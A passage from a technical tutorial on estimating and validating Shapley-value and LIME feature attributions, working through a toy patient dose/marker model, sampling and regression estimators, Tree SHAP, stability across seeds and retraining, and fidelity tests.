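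The average is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. It is much harder for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The problem is then #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. In practice we can explain the weighted sum, called the log-odds, instead. Each feature's share is then its weight × (value − average), as in any linear model, but the shares add up to a difference in log-odds, not probability.

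Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared how hard Shapley values are to compute under three rules for absent features. Baseline and marginal values can be computed efficiently for linear regression, single trees and ensembles that add up the outputs of their trees, even when the features are dependent. Conditional values for the same models are NP-hard to compute if the distribution comes from a real dataset, so an efficient exact algorithm is very unlikely to exist. Shapley values are hard to compute under all three rules for ensembles whose trees vote on a class, and even under the baseline rule for the neural networks they studied.

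*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for binarised neural networks if both the width and the sparsity of the network are fixed. The computation remains hard if only the depth is fixed.

All these results are about exact values in the worst case. They don't rule out good estimates.

### Sampling random orders

The simplest estimator averages each feature's contribution over a random sample of orderings of the features, instead of all of them. Each ordering gives one contribution for every feature.

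Patient A's dose adds 3 in the half of the orders where it arrives after the marker and 0 in the rest, so its contributions have a standard deviation of 1.5:

standard error = 1.5 ÷ √(number of orders)

The standard error for dose and marker is 0.15 with 100 orders and 0.015 with 10,000, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many orders. Age always adds the same amount, so its estimate has no sampling error. The contributions in each order add up to 3.1, so the errors for dose and marker cancel. If the marker comes before dose in 54 of 100 orders, dose gets 1.62 and the marker 1.38 instead of 1.5 each. The total is still 3.1, so checking the sum cannot reveal sampling error.

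These figures assume exact coalition values. If 52 of 100 background patients have a marker of at least 0, the dose terms average 0.12 instead of 0 when only the dose is known. Sampling more feature orders will not correct this error.

A proof in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), which divides a model's performance among its training examples, gives a worst-case guarantee for n players:

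number of orders = 2 × range² ÷ error² × ln(2n ÷ risk)

The range is the gap between the largest and smallest possible coalition values. The risk is the chance we accept that at least one estimate is off by more than the error. For a predicted probability with 20 features, an error of 0.01 and a risk of 5%, the formula gives about 134,000 orders. With 1,000 features it gives about 212,000, although each order is 50 times as long.

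This is usually far too cautious. If a feature's contributions have a standard deviation of only 0.05, about 100 orders are enough for a 95% margin of error of 0.01. It therefore makes sense to monitor the variance of the sampled contributions, as *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) suggests.

Another improvement is to follow each order with its reverse, a strategy that *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) calls simple. Dose comes after the marker in exactly one order of each pair, so a single pair gives Patient A's exact values. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves results about the accuracy of this paired sampling when, as here, no interaction involves more than two features.

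Pairing can also make the estimate worse. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* shows that pairing reduces the variance only if a feature's contributions in an order and its reverse are negatively correlated. Suppose the value is 1 when at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. A feature then contributes only when it arrives second. It is also second in the reverse order, so its contribution is the same in both orders of each pair.

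### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee found a way to get Shapley values from a regression like LIME's. Their method, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear surrogate to the coalition values but replaces LIME's closeness weights with the Shapley kernel:

weight of S = (n − 1) ÷ [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

Here C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the surrogate has to match both exactly. For Patient A, the three numbers must add up to 3.1.

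With three features, a coalition of one gets a weight of 2 ÷ (3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, and a coalition of two gets 2 ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3, so all six of these coalitions count equally. The table shows how well a surrogate with the Shapley values 0.1, 1.5 and 1.5 fits them.

| Coalition | Value | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dose | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Marker | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
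| Age and dose | 0.1 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| Age and marker | 0.1 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| Dose and marker | 3 | 3 | 0 |

To check that no other numbers fit better, call the numbers for dose and marker d and m. Age must then get 3.1 − d − m, and the squared errors add up to:

d² + (d − 3)² + m² + (m − 3)² + 2(d + m − 3)²

The sum of the first two terms is smallest at d = 1.5, and the sum of the next two is smallest at m = 1.5. These values also make the last term 0, so the regression returns 0.1, 1.5 and 1.5.

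The surrogate's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even though the surrogate is off by 1.5 for four of the six coalitions. Unlike in LIME, a poor fit is not a warning sign in Kernel SHAP.

With more features, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions. The smallest and largest coalitions get the most weight. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has about 49,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations than an older method that sampled separately for each feature.

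*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) made the estimates converge faster by pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026). Shapley values depend only on the differences between coalitions and their complements, and pairing removes everything else from the regression. In the table, the surrogate's error is −1.5 both for dose alone and for its complement, age and marker, so it gets the difference between them exactly right. The same is true of the other pairs.

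Leverage SHAP keeps the regression but changes the sampling. It picks a coalition size, with each size about equally likely, and then picks a random coalition of that size (*RelShap*, 2026). According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), a budget proportional to n × (log n)² is enough for its error to follow the usual large-sample formula. The corresponding budget for Kernel SHAP is proportional to n × (log n)⁴. Because the constants are unknown, these rates show only how the budget should grow with n.

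### Tree SHAP

Decision trees avoid the exponential sum because each leaf depends only on the features tested on the way to it. Suppose a tree predicts 3 for patients who are above the standard dose and have a marker of at least 0, and 0 for everyone else. Compare Patient A with a baseline patient whose dose and marker are both negative. A coalition reaches the leaf worth 3 only if it contains both dose and marker, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. The calculation would be the same if the data had a thousand other columns that the tree didn't test.

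Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give the general formula for a single baseline. Suppose a leaf is worth w, and a coalition gets there only if p particular features are present and q others are absent:

- Each of the p features gets w ÷ [p × C(p + q, p)].
- Each of the q features gets −w ÷ [q × C(p + q, q)].

In one example, a leaf worth 4 is reached only if age is present and blood sugar is absent. If age is added first, the total rises by 4, then falls by 4 when sugar is added. If sugar is added first, the total never changes. Averaging over the two orders gives age a value of 2 and sugar a value of −2. Because Shapley values are linear, we can add up the results over all the leaves, trees and background cases.

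*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the original Tree SHAP algorithm. As it moves down a tree, the algorithm tracks what proportion of the coalitions of each size would follow each branch, because the Shapley weights depend on coalition size. Its running time is proportional to trees × leaves × depth², compared with trees × leaves × 2ⁿ for the direct method, where n is the number of features. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, an explanation took 0.08 seconds.

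This version doesn't use background data. If a coalition contains the feature tested at a split, the algorithm takes the branch that matches the case's value. Otherwise it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Lundberg and colleagues described the result as a conditional average, but Van den Broeck and colleagues gave a counterexample. Their hardness results also imply that no efficient correction can make the algorithm compute exact conditional values on real data.

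This path-dependent rule can give different results depending on the layout of the tree. Suppose half of patients are above the standard dose, and 80% of those have a marker of at least 0, compared with 20% of the rest. The tree above can test either the marker or the dose first. Its predictions are the same either way, and their average is 1.2, so the gap to divide for Patient A is 1.8.

| | Dose gets | Marker gets |
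|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, marker tested first | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| Path-dependent, dose tested first | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| Marginal or conditional rule | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The other main version of Tree SHAP applies the marginal rule to a background dataset. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background cases, and the running time grows in proportion to their number. By default, the software uses the marginal rule if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent rule otherwise. Leaving out this optional argument can therefore change what the values mean. For XGBoost classifiers, the values add up to log-odds by default, rather than probabilities.

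Both versions have become much faster to compute. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) notes that in the SHAP package, the computation needed for the marginal version grows with the number of explained cases times the number of background cases, while in newer algorithms it grows only with their sum. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm explained 3 million cases against 5 million background cases, with 127 features, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method.

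For the path-dependent version, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) includes each of the other features with probability p and averages the feature's contribution over p from 0 to 1. In the single-baseline example, dose contributes 3 only when the marker is present, so its average contribution is 3p at a given p and 1.5 over all values of p. In practice, eight values of p were enough to reach the limit of single-precision arithmetic. The method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on ordinary processors across 12 XGBoost models, and XGBoost has adopted it.

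### Shortcuts for neural networks

Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, computes Shapley values for small components of a network, such as a single unit, and passes them backwards through the network as multipliers. A multiplier is a component's change in output divided by its change in input, relative to a reference. Deep SHAP needs far fewer model evaluations than sampling coalitions does, but it treats the features as independent and the network as if it were linear.

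The error this causes can appear even in a single unit. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Both inputs are 1, and both reference values are 0. With only x₁ present the output is 1, with only x₂ it is 0, and with both it is 2, so the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. Between the reference values and the actual inputs, the sum rises by 3 and the output by 2, so Deep SHAP multiplies the inputs' contributions of 2 and 1 by 2/3, which gives 1.33 and 0.67. These also add up to 2, but more computing time would not bring them closer to the exact values.

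We can also train a second network, called an amortised explainer, to output Shapley values directly. Training takes a lot of computation, but each explanation then takes only one pass through the network. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) reports that FastSHAP, a method of this kind, generalises well when its training data are large and diverse. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) trained an explainer for text classifiers. The explainer matched the classifier's behaviour better than Kernel SHAP with 200 samples but worse than estimates that used more computation. An explainer can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so we should compare it with a careful estimate on some of the cases where we plan to use it.

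### The most accurate general-purpose estimators

The leading general-purpose estimators fit a flexible surrogate to the sampled coalition values and then calculate the surrogate's Shapley values. RegressionMSR uses boosted trees, to which it can apply Tree SHAP, and then corrects for the surrogate's errors. OddSHAP, from Fumagalli and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. Sample coalitions together with their complements.
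2. Fit boosted trees to the coalition values to find the most important interactions.
3. Fit a regression that includes single features and those interactions, leaving out any that cannot affect the Shapley values.

They compared 11 estimators on eight models with 14 to 101 features and explained 30 predictions from each model. With about 100 coalitions per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.50, followed by RegressionMSR at 2.62. The table gives mean squared errors for five of the models as multiples of OddSHAP's.

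| Model | Features | Random orders | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, language model | 14 | 13 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Photographs, image model | 16 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Cancer data, trees | 30 | 26 | 8 | 71 |
| Health survey, trees | 79 | 60 | 11 | 4 |
| Crime data, trees | 101 | 21 | 6 | 4 |

RegressionMSR was slightly better than OddSHAP on the two neural networks. A method that assumes no interactions among five or more features beat OddSHAP on most of the tree models where it could run, but did much worse on the networks. How well an estimator performs therefore depends partly on whether its assumptions suit the model.

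All these methods fix their sampling scheme in advance. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead chooses each coalition based on earlier results. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which also provides uncertainty estimates, and it evaluates the coalition expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. However, a run with 2,048 evaluations could take 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts the computing time outside the model by a factor of 233 to 1,634 with about the same accuracy. It chooses coalitions in complementary pairs and refits the surrogate only occasionally.

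ShapleyOG was tested in November 2026 on 15 explanation tasks with 13 to 111 features and budgets of 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It had the lowest average error at every budget and sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Its average rank was between 1.3 and 1.5, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP. It did less well on some small tasks, such as a forest fire model with 13 features, where its average rank was above 3.

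Using fewer evaluations doesn't always save time, because a method's own calculations also take time. With 8,192 evaluations on the larger tasks, ShapleyOG's calculations took about 15 minutes. OddSHAP reached a given accuracy faster when each evaluation took 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG was faster when each took 0.1 seconds or more. Fumagalli and Witter worked on both methods, and the two sets of tests overlap, so an independent comparison would be useful.

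### Choosing a method

The type of model matters most, followed by the number of features and the cost of an evaluation.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Linear model | Exact formula: weight × (value − average) |
| Trees whose outputs add up | Tree SHAP with background data |
| Other model, up to about 13 features | All coalitions |
| More features, fast model | OddSHAP |
| More features, at least 0.1 seconds per evaluation | ShapleyOG |
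| Neural network, very many predictions to explain | Amortised explainer, checked on a sample |

With 13 features there are only 8,192 coalitions, which equals the largest budget in the ShapleyOG tests, so there is little reason to estimate Shapley values instead of computing them exactly. For OddSHAP, the budget should be well above ten coalitions per feature, because below that it returns the Shapley values of its boosted trees. Very long texts need specialised estimators.

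The tolerable error depends on the decision. An engineer looking for one dominant feature can accept a rough estimate, but sampling error can easily swap the ranking of two features with similar values. A pilot run of random orders helps to set the budget by estimating the standard deviation. The required number of orders is then (standard deviation ÷ desired standard error)². Patient A's dose would need 900 unpaired orders for a standard error of 0.05. If we pair each order with its reverse, we should calculate the standard error from the pair averages, because the two orders in a pair are not independent.

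If we can't evaluate enough coalitions for a good estimate, we can group related columns and treat each group as one feature. With 30 columns in ten groups, this reduces the number of coalitions from over a billion to 1,024. *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation* (Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues, 2021) describes a more complex method, which saves time by using groups of related columns to limit which coalitions are evaluated.

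## Checking that an explanation is stable and faithful

An explanation is stable if it changes little when we compute it again or alter details that shouldn't matter. It is faithful, or has high fidelity, if it matches what the model does. A program that named age as the main reason for every prediction would be perfectly stable but wrong about Patient A, whose age accounts for only 0.1 of 3.1 points. Checking stability first still makes sense, because the checks take little work and don't require knowing the right answer.

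### Repeat the explanation with new random seeds

LIME draws random perturbations, and SHAP usually draws random coalitions, random background cases or both. The random seed determines these draws, so running the same explanation with several seeds shows how much it varies by chance.

Patient A's exact Shapley values are 0.1 for age and 1.5 each for dose and marker. Suppose each run uses 100 random patients as background data. If 52 of them have a marker of at least 0 and the sample is otherwise balanced, dose gets 1.56 and marker gets 1.44. If 48 do, the two values swap. Over many runs, the difference between the two values has a standard deviation of about 0.42. Dose and marker each rank first in half the runs, and age almost always ranks last.

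In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with real data. They ran Kernel SHAP five times for each case, with 100 background cases per run, a number common in SHAP's tutorials. They tested decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network. The table gives their results for one of the networks, FT-Transformer.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Top feature changed at least once in five runs | Top three differed between two runs |
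|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 11% | 30% |
| Arrhythmia | 420 | 278 | 55% | about 80% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 8% | 28% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | not given | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 68% | 49% |

One applicant in the German Credit data had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the explanation's top three features were the loan amount, the loan duration and the applicant's existing loans. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history, so a lender who gave the applicant three reasons could have given either list.

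The attributions changed much less than their rankings. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features have similar attributions, so small fluctuations can reorder them. This seems likely for Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of people fell seriously behind on their debts and many attributions are small. A change in ranking then often means that two features are nearly tied, as dose and marker are for Patient A. Readers can't see such near-ties in a ranked list that omits the attribution values.

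More background data made the explanations more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 background cases instead of 100 reduced the share of run pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. Choosing background cases to resemble the full dataset helped less. It reduced changes in the top feature from 68% to 62% on that dataset, and slightly increased them on Diabetes and German Credit. Explanations of confident predictions could also be unstable.

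Repeating a single explanation usually takes little computing time. One run over 9,000 test cases took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case.

LIME usually varies more than SHAP. In the census experiment with binned ages, Patel found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran both methods 50 times on each of 50 cases from four tabular datasets. They counted how many features at the top of each ranking had clearly separate attributions across the runs. For a random forest, SHAP did at least as well as LIME in every case from two datasets, in 96% of cases from the third and in 74% from the fourth.

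But SHAP is not always more stable than LIME. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, explained predictions about sequences of events, such as the steps in a hospital stay. They used 22 datasets and ten random seeds, and scored how similar the explanations were, with 1 as the maximum. With a neural network, LIME scored between 0.28 and 0.96, and its lowest score was on the dataset with the longest sequences. Kernel SHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets. It scored at least 0.78 on seven of the others, but only 0.23 to 0.34 on the remaining three, which had over 300 kinds of event and on which LIME scored about 0.8. When a dataset has many features, it is therefore safer to test SHAP's stability on that dataset than to assume it.

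### Change the background data and the input slightly

A new random sample from the same population should give nearly the same Shapley values. If it doesn't, the sample is too small. Choosing a different population, such as accepted applicants only, changes what the prediction is compared with, so it doesn't test stability.

The software can replace the background data with a few cluster centres, each an average of similar cases. This option, called K-means, makes repeated runs agree closely, but the results can differ from those obtained with the full background data. When Hwang and colleagues compared them for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with K-means and in only 6% with random samples.

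In the dose model, a single cluster centre would be the average patient. Using that patient as the baseline gives dose all the credit for its interaction with the marker. Every run would give exactly the same result, even though using the full population splits the credit equally between dose and the marker.

The next step is to change the input slightly, explain the new prediction, and compare the two explanations. Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that perturbation-based methods tend to do worse on this test than gradient-based ones. But a large change in the explanation is suspicious only if the model's behaviour hasn't also changed.

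Suppose a patient is like A but has a marker of 0.01, which then falls to −0.01. The prediction drops from 3.1 to −2.9, and the Shapley values for dose and marker each drop from 1.5 to −1.5, a total change of 6. Dividing this by the change in the marker, 0.02, gives 300, which makes the explanation look very unstable. Dividing it by the change in the prediction, which is also 6, gives 1, so the explanation changed exactly as much as it should have.

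Conti and colleagues describe the same problem with early stability measures, which compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input. Later measures compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output or in its internal representation of the input. For a classifier, measures based on the output should use the predicted probability, because the predicted class is too coarse. When Patel replaced ages with the midpoints of their bins, 45% to 94% of cases had a large change in the SHAP value for age but no change in predicted class.

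An explanation can also be too stable, as when LIME's default bins give the same explanation to two patients with quite different predictions.

### Compare methods

Many people try a second method to see whether it agrees with the first. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

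Nearly all of them thought it made no sense to compare the numbers directly, since LIME gives weights and SHAP gives shares. They instead checked whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the number of features in both top-k lists divided by k.

For Patient A, the top two features are dose and age under LIME with a close neighbourhood, but dose and marker under Shapley values. Feature agreement is therefore 1/2, although both explanations are correct for what each method measures.

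Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on real data, the median correlation between rankings was below 0.5 for some pairs of methods that people treat as interchangeable. Krishna's team also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

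Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two explanation methods is informative only if the methods share a value function, a baseline and a way of making perturbations. They suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features. For example, one may explain a probability and the other log-odds, or one may treat each word as a feature and the other each sentence. They suggest comparing the value functions next. If no such difference explains the disagreement, sampling error is a likely cause, and more samples should reduce it.

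Agreement between two methods is also weak evidence. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that it cannot show that either method is faithful. For the dose model, a partial dependence plot and a LIME surrogate fitted to all possible patients both show no effect of dose, even though dose strongly affects every patient's prediction.

### Retrain the model

A more demanding check is to retrain the model with a new seed and explain the same prediction again. The explanation can change even when the model is just as accurate as before, particularly if some features are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that one can largely replace another.

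Suppose the hospital records each dose twice, in milligrams and in millilitres. One training run produces a model that uses only the milligrams, and another produces a model that uses only the millilitres. The two models make the same prediction for every real patient. Under the marginal rule, Patient A's Shapley values for the first model are 1.5 for milligrams and 0 for millilitres. For the second model, they are swapped.

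Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can handle such cases well. They consider three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every equally good model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties.

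The theorem applies whenever two equally good models give a pair of features opposite orders. The proof is short:

1. A complete ranking must put either milligrams or millilitres higher. Suppose it is milligrams.
2. A stable ranking must then put milligrams higher for the second model too.
3. But the second model gives millilitres the larger attribution, so a faithful ranking must put millilitres higher. This contradicts step 2.
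4. If the ranking had put millilitres higher in step 1, the first model would produce the same contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program. They state the theorem for a feature's average importance over many cases, but the argument also applies to a single prediction if two models rank its features differently.

The conditional rule for absent features only partly solves the problem. It splits the credit equally between exact copies, but not between features with a correlation of 0.8. In the earlier example, it gave 0.6 to the feature the model used and 0.4 to the other. A model that used the other feature would reverse these numbers, so the order would still flip, though with a smaller gap. Caraker and colleagues report that switching rules made little difference in their experiments, but they admit that the software they used doesn't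 really implement the conditional rule.

### How much retraining changes in practice

The theorem doesn't establish how often equally good models disagree, but Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In a breast cancer dataset, they trained 50 XGBoost models and compared the average SHAP values of two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98. The order flipped between models 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Correlation alone is not enough to make a ranking unstable, though. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order flipped only 2% of the time.

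Overall, 37% of feature pairs were unstable, meaning their order flipped more than 10% of the time. Some of this instability came from the experiment's design, because each model was also tested on different patients. With a fixed set of test patients, the share of unstable pairs fell to 23%.

It is useful to know whether the model or the explainer causes the variation. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on the breast cancer data, and 87% of pairs were unstable. When they kept one network and changed only the background sample for Kernel SHAP, 11% were unstable. Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining generally mattered more on their small datasets, but rerunning the explainer mattered more on the two largest. It therefore makes sense to test retraining early when there are a few hundred cases, while using more background data is probably the better first step when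 there are tens of thousands.

Changing the type of model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP values across models that agree on their predictions, and attributes much of the difference in those values to the type of model.

### Averaging over models or reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their attributions. In the hospital example, milligrams and millilitres would tie at 0.75 each. Averaging gives up completeness in return for stability.

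In simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate for correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model didn't help. Not ranking features whose confidence intervals overlapped cut the flip rate to 0.2–3.1%, but left almost half the pairs unranked.

The number of models needed for a flip rate of about 5% is:

number of models = 2.71 × (standard deviation of the difference ÷ average difference)²

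The difference is one feature's attribution minus the other's, measured across a pilot set of models. If the average difference is half the standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, the formula gives about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues report that the flip rate for this pair fell to zero with 50 models, but they had only 50 models in total, so every average probably used the same 50 models and could not have shown a flip.

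A suggested quick check is to train five models and divide the average difference by its standard error. A result below 1.96 means the order is unreliable. With so few models, the usual t-test threshold of 2.78 would be safer.

Whether to average Shapley values across models depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant needs to know why the bank's actual model rejected them, and 24 other models had no part in that decision. Caraker and colleagues call a fairness audit of a single model a coin flip when a suspect feature is collinear with an innocent one, which is true of what the audit would find after retraining. But if the audit is about the model in use, the Shapley values correctly describe that model, and their instability is a reason not to assume that the next version will be the same.

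One way to avoid the conflict is to make decisions with the average of the models' predictions. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging the models' values for a prediction gives exactly the Shapley values of the combined model. The explanation is faithful to the model that made the decision and fairly stable, but this approach requires running 25 models instead of one.

### Test the surrogate on new perturbations

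An explanation that passes all these checks may still be wrong, so the next step is to test its fidelity. For LIME, we can draw perturbations that weren't used to fit the surrogate and compare its predictions on them with the model's. The usual measure is again R², which can be negative on new perturbations if the surrogate does worse than always predicting the model's average output.

A surrogate's R² depends on where the perturbations come from, so it means little unless the neighbourhood is stated. The surrogate fitted to patients within 0.4 of Patient A is 0.2 × age + 5 × dose. Its R² is 1 on new patients from the same neighbourhood, but about −0.28 on patients up to 0.8 away, some of whom have a marker below 0.

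In practice, surrogates often fit poorly even on the perturbations used to train them, as in Patel's census experiment and Telnoff and colleagues' tests on scanned documents. A low R² is a reason to doubt LIME's weights, but not Kernel SHAP's values. A better test for Kernel SHAP is to compare a few explanations with exact values or with estimates that use many more coalitions.

### Use a case with a known answer

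The most direct way to test fidelity is to explain a model whose workings we know. LIME did well in the test with book and DVD reviews, but it has done worse when different features matter in different parts of the input space.

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on simulated data with eight features. A decision tree used the first three features to divide the cases into six regions, and in each region a different set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region. In three of the regions, LIME mostly selected the features that divided the regions instead of those that determined the label there. When they sampled a tenth as far from one of these cases, LIME mostly selected the features that determined its label.

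The known answer here describes the data, and the forest may not have learned it perfectly. But the success with closer samples suggests that the forest learned the local pattern in that region and that the wide sampling caused the error. The formula for the dose model avoids this uncertainty because it is the model.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues explain a random forest that imitates COMPAS, a system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. LIME chose the same five features, including race and age, in repeated runs and for two different defendants. The researchers conclude from this consistency that the explanations are trustworthy. That goes too far, since LIME could be choosing features that matter across the whole dataset, as it did in their simulation. Even a faithful explanation would describe the random forest rather than COMPAS, which they had no access to.

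We can also plant a feature that gives away the answer, train a model with it, confirm that the model fails without it, and check whether the feature shows up in the explanation. This test is useful for large models that nobody fully understands, but it checks only whether the method can find one dominant feature.

### Delete and insert features

When we don't know the correct explanation, we can use the deletion and insertion tests that Telnoff and colleagues applied to scanned documents. If an explanation ranks the features well, deleting the top-ranked features first makes the prediction fall quickly, and inserting them first makes it rise quickly.

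The table shows the results of both tests on two rankings for Patient A. Here, both tests replace each missing feature with random values and average the predictions. The prediction starts at 3.1 for deletion and 0 for insertion.

| Ranking | Prediction after each deletion | Prediction after each insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Dose, marker, age | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 3, 3.1 |
| Dose, age, marker | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.1, 3.1 |

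The second ranking does slightly better on deletion, even though the marker's Shapley value is 15 times that of age. Once the dose has been deleted, the marker has nothing to interact with, so deleting the marker as well changes nothing. Insertion shows the difference clearly. The two tests can therefore favour different rankings, so both are worth running.

The result of a deletion test also depends on the replacement values. If we replace Patient A's marker with the average value of 0, the prediction stays at 3.1, because the marker is still at least 0. If we use −0.01, the prediction drops to −2.9. The test can favour a method because the two fill in missing features in the same way, as happened in Chen and colleagues' experiment with loans.

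Scores for images depend on similar choices. In Telnoff and colleagues' tests, the text boxes no longer had the best insertion score once the background counted as a region. The plain grid gave the most repeatable rankings, but it had the worst deletion score of the four basic layouts.

A more basic objection is that deletion creates inputs unlike any in the training data. Grey holes in a photograph may lower an image classifier's prediction even if they cover nothing important. The fall in the prediction then partly measures the effect of the holes themselves.

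One response, called remove and retrain, is to retrain the model without the important features, so that the new model has seen such inputs. However, as Krishna and colleagues point out, people often have no access to the model they want to explain. Retraining also tests whether a new model can do without the features, rather than whether the original model used them. If we remove the dose in milligrams, the new model can use millilitres and predict just as well, so the test would suggest that the original model didn't use milligrams even if it did.

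Yaacov and colleagues avoid artificial inputs by using only real cases. They add events in order of importance until every recorded sequence that shares those events has the same predicted class as the sequence they want to explain. The fewer events this takes, the better the ranking. With a neural network on one hospital dataset, LIME's ranking needed 83% of the events and SHAP's 25%. The test works best with plenty of data, because a combination of events that appears in only one recorded sequence passes automatically.

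### What to report

All these checks assume good faith, because a model's owner can make LIME and SHAP show innocuous reasons for a discriminatory model, as Galinkin notes. An honest report should give a reader enough information to repeat the explanation:

- the version of the model, the output explained and the prediction it is compared with
- the features, including any that the analyst grouped together
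- the method and its settings: for LIME, the width, bins and number of samples; for Shapley values, the rule for absent features, the background data and the number of coalitions
- each feature's range over repeated runs, along with any near ties
- whether anyone retrained the model, and what changed
- the fidelity test, its result and the perturbations it used

Hwang and colleagues show how to report repeated runs for the German Credit applicant. These are three of the features:

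| Feature | Median value | Range | Ranks over five runs | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Existing loans | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs, so a list of this applicant's three main reasons would be unjustified. Using more background data and more coalitions might make the ranking stable enough to justify one. If not, the lender should say that several features contributed about equally.

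For collinear features, Caraker and colleagues recommend naming the group, reporting the estimated flip rate and telling readers to treat the group's members as interchangeable. The group's total attribution can still be informative even if the ranking of features within it isn't.

A short report for Patient A could state that the model predicts an improvement of 3.1, compared with an average of 0 over all possible patients. Age contributes 0.1, and dose and marker together contribute 3. Dose and marker each have a share of 1.5, so which one ranks higher changes from run to run when the shares are estimated with 100 background patients. A higher dose raises this patient's prediction, but would lower it if the marker were below 0.

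## Which conclusions an attribution supports

An attribution can pass every check for stability and fidelity and still mislead readers. A feature can have a Shapley value of 0 even though changing it would change the prediction, as with Patient B's dose.

The sign of a Shapley value can also be misleading. Suppose Patient D has the same age as Patient A, 0.5, but a dose of −0.6 and a marker of −0.4. The prediction for D is 0.1 + 3 = 3.1, the same as for A. Every coalition has the same value as for A, so the Shapley values are again 0.1 for age and 1.5 each for dose and marker.

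| | Prediction | Shapley value of dose | Effect of a higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 3.1 | 1.5 | rises 5 per unit |
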